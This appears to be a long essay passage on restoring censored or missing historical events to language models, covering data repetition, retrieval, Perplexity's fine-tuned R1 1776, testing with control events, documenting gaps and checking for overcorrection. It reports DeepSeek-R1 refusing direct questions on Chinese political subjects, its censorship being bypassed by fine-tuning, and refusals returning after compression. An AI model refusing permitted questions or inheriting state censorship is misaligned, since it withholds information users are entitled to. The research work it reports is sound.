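The greater risk is that the model learns nothing from the repeated text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in different proportions. Above a certain proportion, the models quickly memorised most of the biographies, but below it they memorised almost none. Longer training barely helped, and one model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies after being trained on each about 200 times. Gu and colleagues explain that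 a model has limited capacity and uses it where it most improves its predictions, so rare facts may not be worth storing. Larger models can learn rarer facts, so a test on a small model may wrongly suggest that restoring an event is useless.

The model learned more when the researchers discarded some of the biographies. The 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none when the training mix included all 1.28 million. When they kept just over half, so that each appeared more often, it recalled about 40%. When they kept slightly more, 62.5%, recall fell back to almost zero. A developer with room for only a little restored text might therefore teach a model more by concentrating on half of the events. That means choosing to leave out the other half, and the developer should record which events were omitted.

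### Continued pretraining

A developer who already has a trained model can continue its pretraining on the recovered text. This takes much less compute than starting again, but it works poorly if there is little text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to train directly on a small set of documents was ineffective. It proposes first using a language model to write a larger and more varied set of texts from the originals, then training on those.

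O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much varied training examples help a model retain new facts. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. In some runs they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and in others they wrote 24 varied examples of it, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if it had learned them all by repetition, and 46% if it had learned them all from varied examples.

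Whether the model could still use a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. If they taught the next ten facts by repetition, the model answered fewer than 10% of questions about the original fact, however it had first learned it. If they taught the next ten with varied examples, it answered between 44% and 48%. A developer who restores a missing event with varied examples can therefore undo that work by adding later events through repetition.

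Some kinds of variety help more than others. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, trained models on documents about invented events. News articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries improved the models' answers more than structured lists of people, places and facts about the same events, although the models memorised the lists quickly. Gu and colleagues did find that adding one-line summaries of real biographies let a model learn up to 20 times as many facts, but they kept the full articles and asked only for simple details. A short list is probably useful as a supplement to full accounts.

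A model that writes new versions of a document may also add mistakes, or replace an unfamiliar account with the official one it was trained on. The developer should check each version against the original.

### Retrieval at answer time

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. This can supply facts the model never learned. O'Neill and colleagues' original model scored 4% on questions about the invented facts, but 91% when the prompt contained the relevant fact. They marked answers leniently, accepting some that stated the fact without properly answering the question.

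A real system would do worse, because it has to find the right document first. If the search succeeds 70% of the time, those figures imply a score of about 65%. The search may fail when a report uses a code word for the event, or when the only copy is in another language. A company that obeys a censor can also filter the collection, which would leave the same gap there.

Retrieval may help even when a model has learned to avoid a subject. *R1dacted* gave DeepSeek-R1 English translations of the deleted articles from China Digital Times and asked it to summarise them or translate them into another language. R1 showed no censorship in either task, although it often refused direct questions about the same subjects. But a model may still refuse to answer a question, even with the right article in the prompt.

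Someone has to maintain the collection for as long as the service runs, and every answer requires a search and a longer prompt. But users can see which document an answer came from, and the developer can correct or withdraw that document the same day.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Post-training can restore answers that a model has learned to withhold. In the best-known attempt, the American AI search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove Chinese political censorship and released the result in 2025 as R1 1776.

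According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 censored subjects, and Perplexity fine-tuned the model on selected questions and answers. eWeek reports that when R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, it avoided the financial question and repeated China's claim to the island. The fine-tuned model, R1 1776, gave a financial analysis that included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

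Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, describes two sets of tests. In the first, people and language models judged whether answers to more than 1,000 questions in several languages were evasive or overly sanitised. In the second, the model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Neither set measured whether the new answers about censored subjects were true.

*R1dacted* tested this. R1 1776 refused none of the paper's 10,030 prompts. For 600 of them, two OpenAI models judged whether its answer was more accurate than the one the original R1 gave once its censorship had been bypassed. One judge preferred the original R1 in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%. When asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 called him a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to one of the judges, he was neither,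 although he signed the charter. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s.

These percentages don't measure accuracy, because both answers in a pair might be right or both wrong. Language models also made the judgements, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own method. Still, the result is good reason to doubt that a model answers correctly just because it has stopped refusing. R1 evidently had some correct information about Qin, and training it to answer without refusing did not ensure that it used it.

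Compressing the model could also undo the correction. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it answered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. When they stored each parameter in 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, it again refused ten groups of political topics, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running a compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Anyone who corrects a model therefore has to test the exact version that people will use.

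The return of the refusals suggests that Perplexity's training had hidden the old behaviour without removing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly describes R1's censorship as hard to remove but not permanent.

Perplexity's approach could work only because the model had learned about most of these subjects in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, had answered most of the prompts that R1 censored. The 70-billion-parameter version started from Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered questions on all the Chinese political topics that the compressed R1 1776 refused. Questions and answers on 300 subjects can teach a model to stop avoiding those subjects, and perhaps a few facts about each, but they can't teach it about a local protest missing from both the pretraining text and the new answers.

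### An event with 40 surviving documents

Suppose police shot striking miners in a small town, and 40 documents about it survive. All 40 give the month of the shooting, 12 name the mine's owner, and three name the officer who gave the order. Sixteen are copies of one exile newspaper's report, so there are only 25 separate accounts.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) gives an idea of what a model would learn from them. In its experiments with natural text, models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. The table applies these results to the shooting.

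| Fact | Exposures if each document appears once | Exposures if each appears ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the shooting | 40 | 400 |
| Owner of the mine | 12 | 120 |
| Officer who gave the order | 3 | 30 |

Without repetition, the model might learn the month but probably not the officer's name. With ten copies of each document, it would have some chance of learning all three facts. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the copies come to 400,000 tokens, or about one token in 15 million in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The developer has to add the copies after deduplication, which would otherwise remove them.

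These thresholds are only a guide, since Gu and colleagues found that even 200 exposures can be too few for a small model. The concentration of the exposures also matters. If the developer puts the 400,000 tokens into a final training stage of 100 billion tokens, the event will come up about 60 times as often, relative to other text, as it would in a corpus of 5.9 trillion.

Ten identical copies could also teach the model to recite the documents without enabling it to use the information in them. It would be better to write ten varied versions of each document, such as a short news item, a timeline, and a set of questions and answers. The developer then needs to test whether the model can use the information or only recite it.

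The test questions should use different wording from the documents, and some should require the model to combine facts. If the shooting happened in May, for example, the developer could ask whether a miner who left town for good in April could have seen it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used only questions that a strong model could not answer without reading the documents.

The developer also needs control events. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, models became more accurate even on questions about invented events they had not trained on, perhaps because they had learned what such stories usually contain. The developer should therefore find documents on similar shootings, leave them out of training, and ask the same kinds of questions about them. The hypothetical results below show how to interpret this test.

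| Test | Before training | After ten identical copies | After ten varied versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes sentences from the documents word for word | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Answers direct questions about the shooting | 5% | 55% | 65% |
| Answers questions that combine facts about the shooting | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Answers questions that combine facts about the control events | 5% | 15% | 15% |

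After training on identical copies of the documents, the model can recite them and answer direct questions. But on questions that combine facts, it does no better than on control shootings it never read about, so it has not learned to use the facts. After training on varied versions, it scores 35 percentage points higher on the restored event than on the control shootings.

One event gives too few questions for a reliable result, so the developer should restore perhaps 50 events and keep another 50 as controls. Measuring only how well the model predicts documents would be misleading. When O'Neill and colleagues' model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned by repetition, it typically retained 69% of the initial increase in the probability it gave to the original statement.

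The usual overall measure of training progress would not detect the problem either. *What the Loss Curve Misses* tests training with 4-bit numbers, which takes less computation. On synthetic data, this made models much worse at predicting facts they had seen one to four times, but barely affected those they had seen at least 32 times. Common text dominates the overall average, so a method like this could undo the effect of restoring missing material without visibly changing the model's overall score.

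### Recording what cannot be restored

Some facts about the shooting may be permanently lost. Suppose officials reported 12 deaths, hospital workers told the exile newspaper they had counted 60 bodies, and nobody kept a list of names. More training on these documents cannot establish the true number. A good answer would give both figures with their sources and explain that the police destroyed their records.

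An answer should express uncertainty only about what is unknown. If photographs and independent witnesses establish that police fired on the miners, the answer should state this plainly and limit any uncertainty to the death toll. Saying that "accounts differ" about whether the shooting happened would help a government that denies it.

For some questions, a sensitivity analysis can give a range. Suppose a library catalogue shows that newspapers printed 200 reports of the shooting, of which 40 survive, and ten of those blame the police. If historians think between 50% and 90% of the 160 missing reports also blamed the police, the total is 90 to 154 of the 200, or 45% to 77%. The developer can publish that range along with the historians' reasoning.

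Developers should also document the gaps they know about. Ettinger and colleagues' published filtering rules and Lawfare's list of unrecovered addresses are useful models. An entry for the shooting might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing material | The local newspaper's issues for May and June |
| Cause | Deleted on official orders, according to a former editor |
| Evidence that it existed | A library catalogue lists every issue |
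| Searches for copies | Two libraries, the Wayback Machine and an exile newspaper; none found |
| What the corpus contains | 40 documents, with 25 separate accounts |
| Facts affected | Number and names of the dead |
| Left out on request | Three interviews with survivors |

Such entries each take a few hours to research, so developers will probably write them only for important events. They can also endanger people. If only three survivors still live in the town, the last line might identify them, so the developer should leave it out.

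Few users of a chatbot will read the documentation for its training data, so the developer can add the documentation's entries on known gaps to the collection that the chatbot searches. Someone who asks how many miners died would then get an answer that mentions the missing newspapers. This doesn't help with gaps that nobody has noticed, and a long list of known gaps might give the false impression that the rest of the corpus is complete.

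### Writing about people missing from the archive

Some scholars think marking a gap is not enough. In 2008 Saidiya Hartman, who writes about slavery, proposed "critical fabulation", which uses storytelling to describe people whom archives left out. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could help, since they already tend to fill gaps with plausible stories.

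They argue that historians who write only about well-documented people repeat the choices of those who decided whose lives to record. Careful speculation can correct this, but it takes a lot of reading, and archives are too large for scholars to cover by hand. A model could look for gaps and suggest several possible events that fit the surviving evidence, for scholars to investigate.

To test whether models can do this, Sui and colleagues used a collection of writing by and about Black people, much of it hard to obtain. They removed the documents that appeared to be in the training data of one family of open models, then chose 156 people who were mentioned rarely or not at all in that data. A language model wrote a timeline of each person's life from the remaining documents. The researchers hid one event at a time and asked other models to fill it in, given the rest of the timeline and a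 range of dates. A program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the hidden event.

GPT-5 scored highest, at 59.7%, and most models scored below 50%. On average, the models did best on people's roles, such as a job or an office (44.8%), and worst on thoughts and opinions (24.9%). That is a serious weakness, because records such as the Dutch wills leave out what enslaved people thought.

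The test is probably also easier than the real task. The hidden events had all survived in the archive, and the researchers hid them without regard to their content, whereas real events are often missing because of their content. If officials recorded a woman's baptism and sale but not her attempt to escape, a model that has learned what timelines usually contain will tend to suggest another event of the kind that officials recorded. A real gap also has no hidden answer to check against, so nobody would know which suggestions were among the 40% or more that were wrong.

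Sui and colleagues insist that speculation must not become fact, and they want models to offer several possibilities instead of one story. But they leave ethical safeguards and a way of tracking each story's origin to future work, and both are needed before anyone publishes such stories in large numbers. If a museum puts a model's account of an enslaved woman on its website, with a note in the margin that it is imagined, extraction software may strip out the note, and a later model would then learn the story as history. Her descendants might also find an invented life attached to their ancestor's name.

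A museum could reduce the risk by stating within the story's sentences which parts are imagined, and by asking crawlers not to save the page. Developers should keep such stories out of training data and the collections their systems search for facts. With those precautions, the method could help historians decide where to look next, although it does not recover the missing text.

### Who decides what the full record is

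Every remedy depends on someone's judgment about what the record should contain. For R1 1776, experts working for Perplexity, an American company, chose the 300 subjects, and the company describes the resulting information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". *R1dacted* treats an OpenAI model as a relatively neutral reference on China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far DeepSeek-R1's answers differ from those of other models, and acknowledges that most of those models are Western and that a different selection could change the results.

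A critic might object that Perplexity has simply replaced Chinese political choices with American ones. This is fair as a criticism of the choice of subjects, since a list that Americans drew up to correct a Chinese model will naturally cover little of what American sources leave out. It is weaker as a criticism of particular facts. Whether police shot the miners doesn't depend on the nationality of the person asking, and anyone with access to the documents can check. A developer who restores documents that a censor removed makes that check possible, even for people who disagree with the developer.

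Developers can reduce the problem by asking historians in the country, exiles and supporters of the government to nominate events. They could then publish the full list with the reasons for each rejection. Exiles have their own politics, and people inside the country may not be free to say what they think, so neither group should decide alone. If people agree on the facts but dispute their meaning, developers can include the competing interpretations in the corpus.

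### Testing for overcorrection

Training a model to stop shielding a government from criticism may also make it agree with any negative claim about that government, true or false. Perplexity's published tests would not detect this, because they measured evasion, and a false accusation is not evasive.

Quelle and colleagues' test is a starting point because it compares claims critical of China with harmless political claims. In ten of the 19 models they tested, willingness to write posts about the critical claims was either lower by less than 10 percentage points or not lower at all. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to write about the critical claims. The researchers attribute this to general caution about politics, but in a newly "uncensored" model, such a gap could be a sign of overcorrection. However, all their critical claims were well documented, so the test can't show whether a model would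 also accept false ones.

A fuller test would have the model judge whether each of a set of claims is true, using both true and false claims, some critical of the government and some favourable to it. The invented figures below show the share of claims that each of three models accepts as true.

| Claim about the government | Censored model | Well-corrected model | Overcorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
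| Critical and true | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Critical and false | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Favourable and true | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Favourable and false | 60% | 10% | 5% |

A tester who used only the first row would rate the overcorrected model best of the three. The developer should run the test before and after the correction and include the same kinds of claims about other countries. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* uses a similar control. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 about American politics. If correcting a model on China also changes its answers about America, the training has had a wider effect than intended.

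The false claims need as much research as the true ones, because if a rumour on the list turns out to be correct, the test will have penalised models for accepting it.
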